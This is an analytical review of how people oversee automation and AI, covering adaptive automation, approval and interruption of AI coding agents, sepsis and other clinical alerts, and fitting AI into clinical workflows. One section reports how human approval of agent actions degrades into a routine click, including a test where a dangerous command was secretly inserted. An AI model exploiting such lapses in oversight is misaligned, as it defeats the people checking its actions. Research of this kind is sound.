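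Asking for people's consent can also keep them alert. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer made the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots who made this decision themselves responded faster on a separate monitoring task. Both kinds of automation reduced tracking error compared with manual control, so these pilots still got much of the benefit of automation. Army aviators likewise kept better track of which tasks were automated when handover was voluntary.

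### Who starts the change

Automation is adaptive if the system itself changes the level of automation, and adaptable if the user does. An adaptive system needs a trigger, such as an event, a drop in performance or a sign of strain. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that reduces automation when a controller's vigilance falls, giving the controller more to do. The voluntary handovers in the Army experiment combined the two approaches, because the system suggested a change and the pilot decided whether to make it.

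Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies and reported that, compared with fixed automation or manual control, adaptive automation reduced workload by about 0.50 standard deviations and improved performance by about 0.35 and measures of safety by about 0.30. Adaptive automation seemed to work best when triggered by the operator's state and worst when triggered by performance, perhaps because people feel corrected when a machine steps in after a mistake.

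These figures deserve little weight. Johnson gives them only approximately, and all three have intervals of exactly ±0.25, although they cover different outcomes and presumably different sets of studies. Real pooled results would rarely be so uniform. The individual experiments that Johnson cites are more informative. In one pair, people under high stress used more active strategies and felt more confident when they controlled the level of automation themselves, while changes triggered by performance sometimes increased fatigue and anxiety.

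A reliable trigger for changing the level of automation is also hard to choose. In the air traffic experiment, students were less likely to catch a missed conflict when they had recently reported more workload or fatigue than was usual for them. But Griffiths and colleagues failed to replicate several relationships from their earlier study. For example, rising trust had predicted slower recovery in that study, but here it predicted that students would catch more of the missed conflicts. A system that reduced automation whenever trust rose would have done so when students were more likely to catch missed conflicts.

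### Planning and acting with an AI agent

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a booking system. Its user can control it by editing the plan, approving each step or interrupting the work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan editing and step-by-step approval with 248 people recruited online. An agent built on GPT-3.5 planned and carried out six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and change each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

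| Correct results | No control | Steps only | Plan only | Plan and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip (sound plan, difficult choice later) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

User control made no reliable difference overall, because it helped in some tasks and hurt in others. The currency plan combined two transactions in one step, so the agent skipped one of them unless the user split the step. The alarm plan was already correct, and people who edited it made it worse. In the trip task, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request, and users could correct this only while the agent was working.

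People were poor at telling which plans needed attention. Going by the paper's averages, among those who could not edit the plans, about 87% trusted the sound ones and about the same share trusted the flawed ones. Some of that trust was reasonable, since the agent paid the credit card bill correctly 78% of the time despite a flawed plan. Still, a user who trusts both kinds equally has no way to decide which plans to focus on. Controlling both the plan and the steps also increased users' mental load.

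Current agents make far fewer mistakes of this kind than GPT-3.5 did, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot among many sound plans.

*AI, Take the Wheel* describes quiz tournaments in which AI teammates could answer some questions without showing anyone their answer first. A team could withdraw this control by muting an AI, which then stayed silent on those questions for the rest of the game. One team muted an AI immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a question about Christ.

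Muting the AI helped eight of the nine teams, and they captured 79% of the points that perfect timing would have gained. But only 9% of the 387 decisions came at the best moment. Another 73% came too late, often after the AI had lost the team points, and 18% came too early, by about ten questions on average. Teams responded mainly to the AI's recent accuracy, which they could learn only by letting it make mistakes. A badly timed decision would do less harm if people could reverse it or apply it to one subject at a time.

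### Why approval becomes a routine click

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports newer figures that Anthropic released in August 2026. Users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of plans. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent while researchers secretly replaced one routine request with a dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after more than 50 requests.

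The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue. But about 83% of testers missed the command even early on, so fatigue cannot be the main reason they missed it. Some may not have understood the command, and testers in an isolated environment had little to lose by approving it. Anthropic was also replacing these requests with automatic screening when it published the figures, which gave it a reason to emphasise how badly the requests worked.

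Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But it also means that reading a request carefully rarely prevents harm. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly. A user who recognised every dangerous request would still spend almost three hours reading for each one they blocked. At the testers' success rate of 13.6%, it would take about 20 hours. Meanwhile, each click on the approve button is rewarded immediately because the work continues, and the button is always in the same place.

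People approved machine prompts out of habit before AI agents existed. Operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had to press a key to resume treatment after frequent faults. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes how pressing the key became automatic, so that operators also did it when the machine was delivering massive overdoses. Six patients received such overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

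Plans may get more attention because they arrive once, before the work starts, and describe the work in terms the user understands. But the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that users recognize dangerous plans. Many users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want a different approach, and participants in the plan-then-execute experiment trusted flawed plans as much as sound ones.

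### From approving steps to interrupting

With experience, many users stop approving each step. Blockchain News reports figures from a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.)

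In effect, these users had moved from consent to veto. Their interruptions may mean they were watching for trouble, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* suggests. It may simply be that, with approvals turned off, they had to interrupt to stop a bad step they could otherwise have refused. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who give up early, so the figures don't show how any one person changed.

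A veto works only if the user is watching and has time to act. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, the median turn lasted 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes in case something goes wrong. The agent can help by stopping when it is unsure, though only with problems it recognises. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as users interrupted it.

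Designers can make approval more useful by having the agent ask for it less often. An agent can edit a file without asking if the user can easily restore the old version, and save its requests for actions that are hard to undo or depend on something only the user knows. The trip task depended on such knowledge, because the user could compare the itinerary with what they wanted. A request should describe the consequence as well as the command. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code) and may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A request that read "delete these 12 branches from the shared server" would give that user a reason to stop.

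## Alerts and interruptions

When an AI agent interrupts someone to ask for approval, that person gave it the task and probably expects to hear from it, but an alert often interrupts someone who is busy with something else. For example, an emergency doctor may be stitching a wound when a sepsis tool calculates that a patient two rooms away is getting worse. Whether the interruption is worthwhile depends on how often such alerts are right and what the doctor can do about them.

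### From a score to an alert

Designers make choices at each step in turning a prediction into an alert. In a hospital, for example, a model might give each patient a score from 0 to 100 and update it every 15 minutes. A threshold determines which scores are high enough to trigger an alert. The alert then goes to a nurse, doctor or pharmacist, for instance, through a channel such as a pop-up, an icon in the patient's record or a phone message. Finally, the hospital decides whether the recipient must respond, such as by examining the patient or giving a reason for dismissing the alert.

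*Impact of a Sepsis Quality Improvement Initiative on Clinical and Operational Outcomes* describes two sepsis alerts used at an 800-bed hospital in Baton Rouge, Louisiana. One appears when a patient arrives and is based on vital signs and a nurse's questionnaire. The other goes to the treating clinician and is based on a commercial model that updates its score every 20 minutes. Staff can order a blood test from either alert, which gives a clinician who doubts the alert an obvious next step. The test sorts patients into three groups (sepsis unlikely, possible or probable), each with its own care recommendations.

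### Why most alerts are false

Even a fairly accurate model produces mostly false alerts if the illness is rare. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients who trigger an alert, specificity is the share of other patients who do not, and prevalence is the share of all patients who are ill. Then

share of alerts that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

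Suppose 2% of patients are ill, which is 20 in every 1,000. The table compares two thresholds for the same hypothetical model.

| Per 1,000 patients | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 65% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| True alerts | 16 | 13 |
| False alerts | 98 | 29 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 14% | 31% |
| Ill patients missed | 4 | 7 |

The higher threshold misses three more patients but produces 69 fewer false alerts, or 23 fewer for each extra patient missed. If a false alert takes five minutes to check, this saves staff almost six hours. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed patient suffers and what else staff could do with the time.

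Greater sensitivity alone would barely change the share of true alerts. If the model caught all 20 ill patients and still raised 98 false alerts, only 17% of its alerts would be true. Specificity matters far more because the false alerts come from the 980 patients who are not ill.

### Sepsis alerts in practice

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

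The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way partly predicts what doctors have already noticed. In the Michigan data, the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

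Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own past patients. It had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 and did better than the original on every measure. The table shows the results when each health system's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

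| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

MetroHealth had the highest specificity, but a larger share of flagged patients in Oregon had sepsis, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The thresholds also varied widely, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more sepsis cases or get far more false alerts than it expected.

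These results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order both could make the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. However, sepsis rates did not change significantly after the hospitals introduced the new version, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

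The last row of the table looks worse than the one above it because the same patient can cross the threshold many times. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined this problem at three hospitals in the Boston area, where the model was running without showing alerts to staff. When they counted each hospitalisation once, there were six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, there were 24. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse would experience. (The hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients, which probably made both figures worse.)

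Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for a few hours, but this can hide a useful alert. Suppose a patient's pain triggers a false alert at noon and sepsis begins at 5 p.m. With an eight-hour mute, staff get no new alert until 8 p.m. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight-hour muting, the AUC in the hourly analysis fell from 0.62 to 0.53, and they suspect that early false alerts hid later useful ones. A hospital could let a new alert through if the score rose sharply during the mute, though the study did not test this.

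### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many false or unimportant alerts may stop responding to them, which is called alert fatigue. Discussions of it often confuse ignoring an alarm when it sounds with no longer checking for problems when there is no alarm, but the two need different remedies.

People often ignore alarms. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*). As with the high approval rates for AI agents' requests, the override rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 7.3% of 382 medication alerts, all of types that doctors frequently overrode, were clinically relevant. Doctors who overrode all of them would usually have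 been right, but they would also have dismissed the 28 that were relevant.

If false alarms make people respond less often, a less sensitive system can help more patients. In the example above, suppose doctors act on 60% of alerts with the lower threshold and 90% with the higher one. They would help about ten of the 16 patients caught with the lower threshold and about 12 of the 13 caught with the higher one. The lower threshold helps more patients only if doctors act on its alerts at least 81% (13 ÷ 16) as often as on those from the higher threshold.

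Staff can reasonably stop checking patients without an alert only if the system misses few who are ill. With the lower threshold, about one in 220 patients without an alert is ill, compared with one in 50 of all patients. Raising the threshold makes alerts more believable, but about one in 140 patients without an alert is then ill, so the absence of an alert is less reassuring. With the original Epic model, the absence of an alert meant very little. According to the figures in the 2021 validation, about one in 18 hospitalisations without an alert involved sepsis, compared with one in 15 overall.

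Fewer false alarms would make people more willing to respond, but staff also need to know when the system is likely to miss something. For instance, the second version of Epic's sepsis model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. In Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria in that hour and had no blood count available, so a nurse there should not take the lack of an early alert as a sign that a patient does not have sepsis.

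### Pop-ups, passive displays and a dedicated recipient

Interruptive alerts, such as pop-ups, appear on top of the clinician's work and require a response, while passive alerts, such as icons in the margin, have no effect until someone looks at them. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a randomised trial in neurology clinics, using a model that estimates the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. When the estimate was 2% or more, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in the panel summarising the patient's record. In about half of these visits, the clinician also got a pop-up.

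Clinicians chose to assess the patient's risk in person in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with only the panel, so the rate was about 11 times as high with the pop-up. The paper describes this as an 18-fold difference in rates, but 18 is the odds ratio.

In 121 visits, clinicians responded to the pop-up by choosing to assess the risk, but the patients' notes contained an assessment for only 63 of those visits. That is 22% of all visits with the pop-up, compared with 4% for the panel alone. The 4% may be too low, because the paper seems to count only assessments that followed a click in the alert. In the previous year, without any alert, clinicians recorded assessments for 8% of similar visits. The pop-up clearly changed what clinicians did, but there is no sign that the panel alone did.

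The trial provides little evidence about alert fatigue, because its 71 clinicians saw an average of about four pop-ups each in six months. It also could not show whether the alerts prevented suicide attempts, since the researchers found no attempts in either group within 30 days. The model's average risk estimate of just over 3% implied about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Either the estimates were poorly calibrated for these clinics, or some patients sought help elsewhere and the records did not include it.

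Some alerts block an action until the clinician takes an extra step. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a system in which doctors had to phone the laboratory to order a duplicate of certain tests. They phoned after only 3% of the alerts, and the system avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone. This worked partly because a computer can identify a duplicate order with near certainty. A similar block based on a sepsis prediction would mostly obstruct doctors who were right. According to the paper, interruptive alerts can also delay treatment.

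An alert can also go to someone who has time set aside to deal with it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients who had sepsis. For about half of them, the hospital added a warning flag to the record and automatically notified a pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks (a median of 24.1 against 22.5). The hospital introduced the flag and the notification together, so the trial doesn't show how much the pharmacist contributed. The arrangement is still promising because a pharmacist can prepare the drug while the doctor is busy, although, unlike a pop-up, it requires staff.

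A pop-up suits a rare alert that calls for prompt action, especially if the response is short, such as asking a few questions about suicide. Information that is useful only for a particular decision can go in a passive display, if the clinician will look there when making that decision. If most alerts are false but each needs some judgement, a dedicated person can check them before anyone interrupts the doctor.

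### Whether sepsis alerts help patients

In an early large study of a deployed system, Adams and colleagues (2022) examined the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning tool that monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics, mortality was lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But the study did not randomly assign patients to a quick or slow response. Clinicians may have confirmed the clearest cases fastest, or had more time on days when all patients received better care. The study adjusted for how ill patients were but could not rule out such differences. Scientific American reports that Saria, whose team developed TREWS, founded a company, Bayesian Health, to work on it.

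Randomised trials give better evidence. In one at a Thai hospital, according to the 2026 review, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients with sepsis who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46, so the benefit went mainly to patients who would otherwise have waited more than an hour. These figures do not measure survival.

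In a trial led by Yaseen Arabi in Saudi Arabia, wards in five hospitals switched from hidden to visible sepsis alerts in stages so that researchers could compare the two, according to Critical Care Reviews. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts. Patients with an alert were also more likely to have a lactate test and receive intravenous fluid.

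Those alerts came from a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, not from machine learning. Wong, Currey and colleagues consider Epic's second version more accurate than this rule, but their study did not test whether using Epic's version saves lives. More accurate predictions will not necessarily help patients more, because the benefit also depends on how staff respond and how good care already was.

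Studies without randomisation mostly also link sepsis alerts to fewer deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system (an interval of 9% to 29%). In such comparisons, a general improvement in care can look like an effect of the alerts. In *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of English hospital groups, the odds of death fell by 5% to 12% after the groups introduced sepsis screening. Mortality was already changing before the screening began, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the reduction remained significant in two of the three groups.

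### What the recipient needs to know

An alert that contains only a score leaves the recipient to find out what is wrong. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses what they would want instead. Ten wanted information they could act on, especially trends in vital signs. Nine wanted context such as the patient's medical history, seven wanted short, optional explanations, and six wanted an indication of how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. One nurse suggested that an alert should name sepsis as the likely problem rather than report only a temperature or heart rate.

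The researchers also showed the clinicians predictions with explanations from two methods that disagreed about which readings mattered most. Most clinicians did not mind the disagreement, because they would have examined the patient either way and cared more about whether the alert was right. This is sensible if clinicians use the explanation only to decide where to look first. However, every prediction in the exercise was correct, so the interviews do not show how clinicians would react to a false alert with a plausible explanation. Twelve of the clinicians also linked their trust in an alert to whether it agreed with their own thinking, but an alert is most valuable when the clinician has not yet suspected the problem.

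More context can also make an alert harder to use. In *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), 13 people classified possible attacks on a computer network. An AI assistant selected the information most relevant to each alert, such as packet counts or details of the data sent, and showed evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer. Participants worked with all the information and with the assistant's selection, in varying order, before a final round in which they could switch between the two.

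| | All information | AI's selection | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Time per alert | 187 s | 142 s | 183 s |
| Trust in the explanations | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

Participants were faster and more accurate when they saw less, but they rated the explanations as slightly more trustworthy when they saw everything. When they could switch between the two views, the views sometimes supported different answers, and participants had trouble deciding which to believe. Singh and colleagues suggest that the option to switch may suit experts better.

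The improvement depends on very few cases. Each person judged four alerts per condition, and seven of the 11 additional correct answers came from a single kind of alert, in which harmless traffic looked like an attack. Twelve of the 13 participants had never used an intrusion detection system, and the assistant had learned from simulated analysts. An experienced analyst might notice something useful in the information the assistant left out. The condition with the option to switch always came last, when participants may have been tired.

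A useful sepsis alert for a doctor stitching a wound might read: "Bed 12: possible sepsis within 12 hours. One in four patients with this alert develops sepsis. Since 2 p.m., breathing rate has risen from 18 to 26 and systolic pressure has fallen from 118 to 96. No lactate test has been ordered. Examine by 4:30 or pass to the charge nurse."

This hypothetical message identifies the patient and the problem, and the probability it gives should come from the hospital's own records. The doctor can check the trends at the bedside, and the missing test suggests what to do next. The deadline and the nurse matter because the doctor may be unable to leave the other patient. A button marked "already treating" would let the doctor quickly dismiss an unnecessary alert. The hospital could count those clicks to find out how often its alerts come too late to be useful.

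## Fitting AI into existing work routines

Alerts interrupt people's work, but most AI results have to fit into it. The same result can save time at one step of a job and waste it at another, so where it appears matters as well as how accurate it is.

### Where an AI result can enter

Suppose a radiologist reads 60 chest X-rays a day. The images arrive in a worklist. The radiologist opens the next one in a viewer, compares it with the patient's earlier images, looks for anything abnormal, dictates a report and signs it. In some hospitals, a colleague then reads the image again. An AI that detects possible tumours could fit into this routine in at least five ways.

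| AI result | Added work | If the radiologist disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| In a separate program | The radiologist opens the program, finds the patient again and copies anything useful into the report | The AI's finding stays in the other program, where nobody else may see it |
| In a panel in the viewer | The radiologist looks at each mark and dismisses the false ones | The radiologist's report stands, and the viewer can keep a record of the dismissed mark |
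| As a reordered worklist | Little for the radiologist, but someone must make sure that low-ranked images don't wait too long | The radiologist discovers an urgent case only after it has waited at the bottom of the list |
| As a draft report | The radiologist compares the draft with the image and corrects it | The AI's finding stays in the report unless the radiologist deletes it |
| In place of the second reading | The hospital has to arrange for someone to settle disagreements | A colleague decides, or the radiologist looks again |

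The separate program adds a second workflow, with its own login, patient search and record. The extra steps take time, the radiologist may open the wrong patient's file, and the hospital is left with two records that may contradict each other.

If a busy radiologist does nothing, an AI finding shown in a separate program never reaches the report, whereas one already in a draft report goes through unchecked. A hospital could therefore change how often its staff follow the AI just by changing where the AI's findings appear. A draft also shows the radiologist the AI's answer before they have formed their own, which can anchor their judgement.

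### A time account

A simple account shows whether a tool saves time:

net gain per case = time saved × share of cases helped − (opening + checking + correcting time)

Suppose the AI saves four minutes on half of the X-rays, but every result takes one minute to check, including any corrections, and another minute to open in a separate program. The average net gain is 4 × 0.5 − (1 + 1) = 0 minutes per X-ray. If the AI is equally accurate but its results appear in the X-ray viewer and take 0.1 minutes to open, the gain is 4 × 0.5 − (0.1 + 1) = 0.9 minutes per X-ray, or 54 minutes over 60 X-rays.

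The radiologist spends time opening the tool and checking its output in every case but saves time in only some of them. To be worth opening every time, the tool must help in more than half of the cases with the separate program, but in only 28% with the panel. A radiologist who could tell in advance which half of the cases would benefit could open the separate program only for those and save an average of one minute a case, even though it is slower than the panel.

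Skipping the check would increase the time saved with the panel from 0.9 to 1.9 minutes, but a tally of time saved would not show the mistakes that staff missed. A hospital that judges a tool only by the time it saves therefore gives staff a reason to skip the check.

The extra work and benefits of an AI tool also need to be assessed separately for each person, because the one who does the work may not be the one who benefits. Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019) visited three American hospitals that implant mechanical heart pumps for their paper *Unremarkable AI*. At one, a nurse practitioner had typed in each patient's data so that cardiologists could see a computer model's prediction at their weekly meeting. The hospital stopped after a year, when two journal articles reported that the model was badly calibrated. Staff also complained about the typing, so it is unclear how much each reason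 contributed. But the hospital's record system contained four other prediction models, which clinicians said they never used because each required someone to enter all the data by hand.

### A fast result in a slow clinic

In Thailand, nurses photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to check for retinopathy, eye damage that can cause blindness. Nurses usually collected several weeks' worth of normal-looking images and emailed them to an eye specialist, who replied within one to two weeks. Google developed an AI that could, in principle, replace the slowest step in this routine by assessing an image in less than ten minutes with over 90% accuracy.

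For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that tried an AI for screening patients from photographs. Its designers had set it to reject images too poor to assess reliably, but many clinics took their photographs in bad light. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the AI rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses spent time retaking or editing the rejected images, and slow internet connections delayed uploads. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a day, although people had been waiting since 6 a.m.

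The nurse could not overrule the AI, so a patient whose image was rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Under the new routine, most patients got an answer on the spot instead of waiting weeks, but those with rejected images could lose a day of work to an unnecessary journey. An average time per patient would not have shown this difference.

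The researchers changed the rule during the study. Specialists began reviewing the rejected images together with the patients' records before anyone decided on a referral, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. In effect, the clinics returned to the old routine for the cases the AI could not handle.

Some nurses did benefit. They had complained to Beede and colleagues that doctors dismissed their assessments, and they hoped to use the AI's results as support. One nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own worked much better with the tool, according to Beede. The study did not measure total working time before and after the change, so it is better evidence of how the delays arose than of how large they were.

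### Drafts that physicians mostly deleted

A tool can also fail to save work even when its output is reasonably accurate. In *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues (2025) tested AI-drafted reports on nerve and muscle tests at an Israeli hospital. They randomly assigned 200 patients to receive either a report written by a physician alone or one drafted by AI and revised by a physician. The AI was several copies of a model similar to GPT-4o, each handling a different part of the task. Three physicians wrote the reports, switching methods from day to day, and three other specialists scored them without knowing which method was used.

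| | AI draft | Draft revised by physician | Physician alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Length | 205 words | 93 words | 77 words |
| Recommendations | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The physicians removed more than half of the text and most of the recommendations. Some of the advice was generic, such as a weight-loss programme for every patient with a body mass index above 30. The final reports were no better than those the physicians wrote alone, but those already scored close to the maximum of 1, which left little room for improvement.

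The physicians rated the tool 4.0 out of 5 for improving the quality of their reports, but the blinded specialists did not find an improvement. The physicians rated it only 2.0 for efficiency and 1.7 for both ease of use and reducing workload, which they blamed on an awkward interface and the lack of a connection to their usual reporting software. Only three physicians gave ratings, and they disagreed widely about efficiency. Gorenshtein and colleagues did not measure how long each report took, so the tool's overall effect on the physicians' time is unknown.

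Better integration might not have been enough. The AI correctly identified 70 of 75 abnormal tests and 23 of 25 normal ones, but a physician had to interpret every test to know which seven it had misjudged. The draft therefore replaced only the typing, and the physicians' own reports were just 77 words long. Gorenshtein and colleagues suggest using such a tool for simple cases, where a draft might need fewer corrections, but they did not test this in their trial.

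### Mammography: removing a second reading

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, so an AI can replace one of the readings. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to a routine in which an AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results.

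| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The trial narrowly met its aim of showing that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse than double reading on this measure. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* presents the 12% as a reduction, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

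The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Interval cancers count here as the cancers that screening missed. Calculated from the table, the detection rate was about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Radiologists using AI therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. This means most of the additional cancers would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. Longer follow-up would help to distinguish these possibilities.

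The saving in work is clearer. ICT Health reports that an earlier analysis of the trial found a 44% reduction in screen-reading workload. If this counts readings, and each mammogram would otherwise have had two, then roughly one mammogram in eight in the AI group still got a second reading, presumably those most likely to show cancer.

Radiologists still read every mammogram in their usual role, and the AI did not give them a draft to correct or a form to complete. However, only one radiologist reads a mammogram that the AI rates as low risk, so no colleague can catch a cancer that this radiologist misses. The trial's results suggest that such cases were not common enough to cancel the benefits. These results apply to this AI in this programme, and a hospital where only one radiologist reads each mammogram could not save work by removing a second reading.

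### AI note-taking

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note for the patient's record. Both the visit and the note are already part of the doctor's work. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, a 2026 evaluation in England, explains that an integrated scribe can also enter information directly in the record, so the doctor doesn't have to copy it.

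*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 238 physicians. One group used Nabla, another used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, and a third wrote notes as usual. Over two months, Nabla reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the third group (an interval of 1.8% to 17.2%). For DAX, the reduction was 1.7%, which could be due to chance. The two intervals overlap widely, so the trial does not establish that Nabla is the better product.

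Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits. If Nabla's whole benefit came from the 29.5% of visits in which physicians used it, the time saving in those visits was about 32%. This estimate is rough because physicians may have chosen the visits that suited the scribe best. Reports of time saved should include the share of cases in which the tool helped, because a large saving in a few cases can look small when averaged over all of them.

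UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a second randomised trial, which introduced an AI scribe to 66 practitioners in three waves of 22. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* appears to cover the same trial. Practitioners wrote 38% of their notes with AI, and documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day.

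Larger but non-randomised data show similar results. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a comparison of more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not. Those with scribes spent about 13 minutes less a day in the record system. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a 2026 review that seems to refer to the same study, gives the saving as 13.4 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, or less than 3%. Clinicians with scribes also saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

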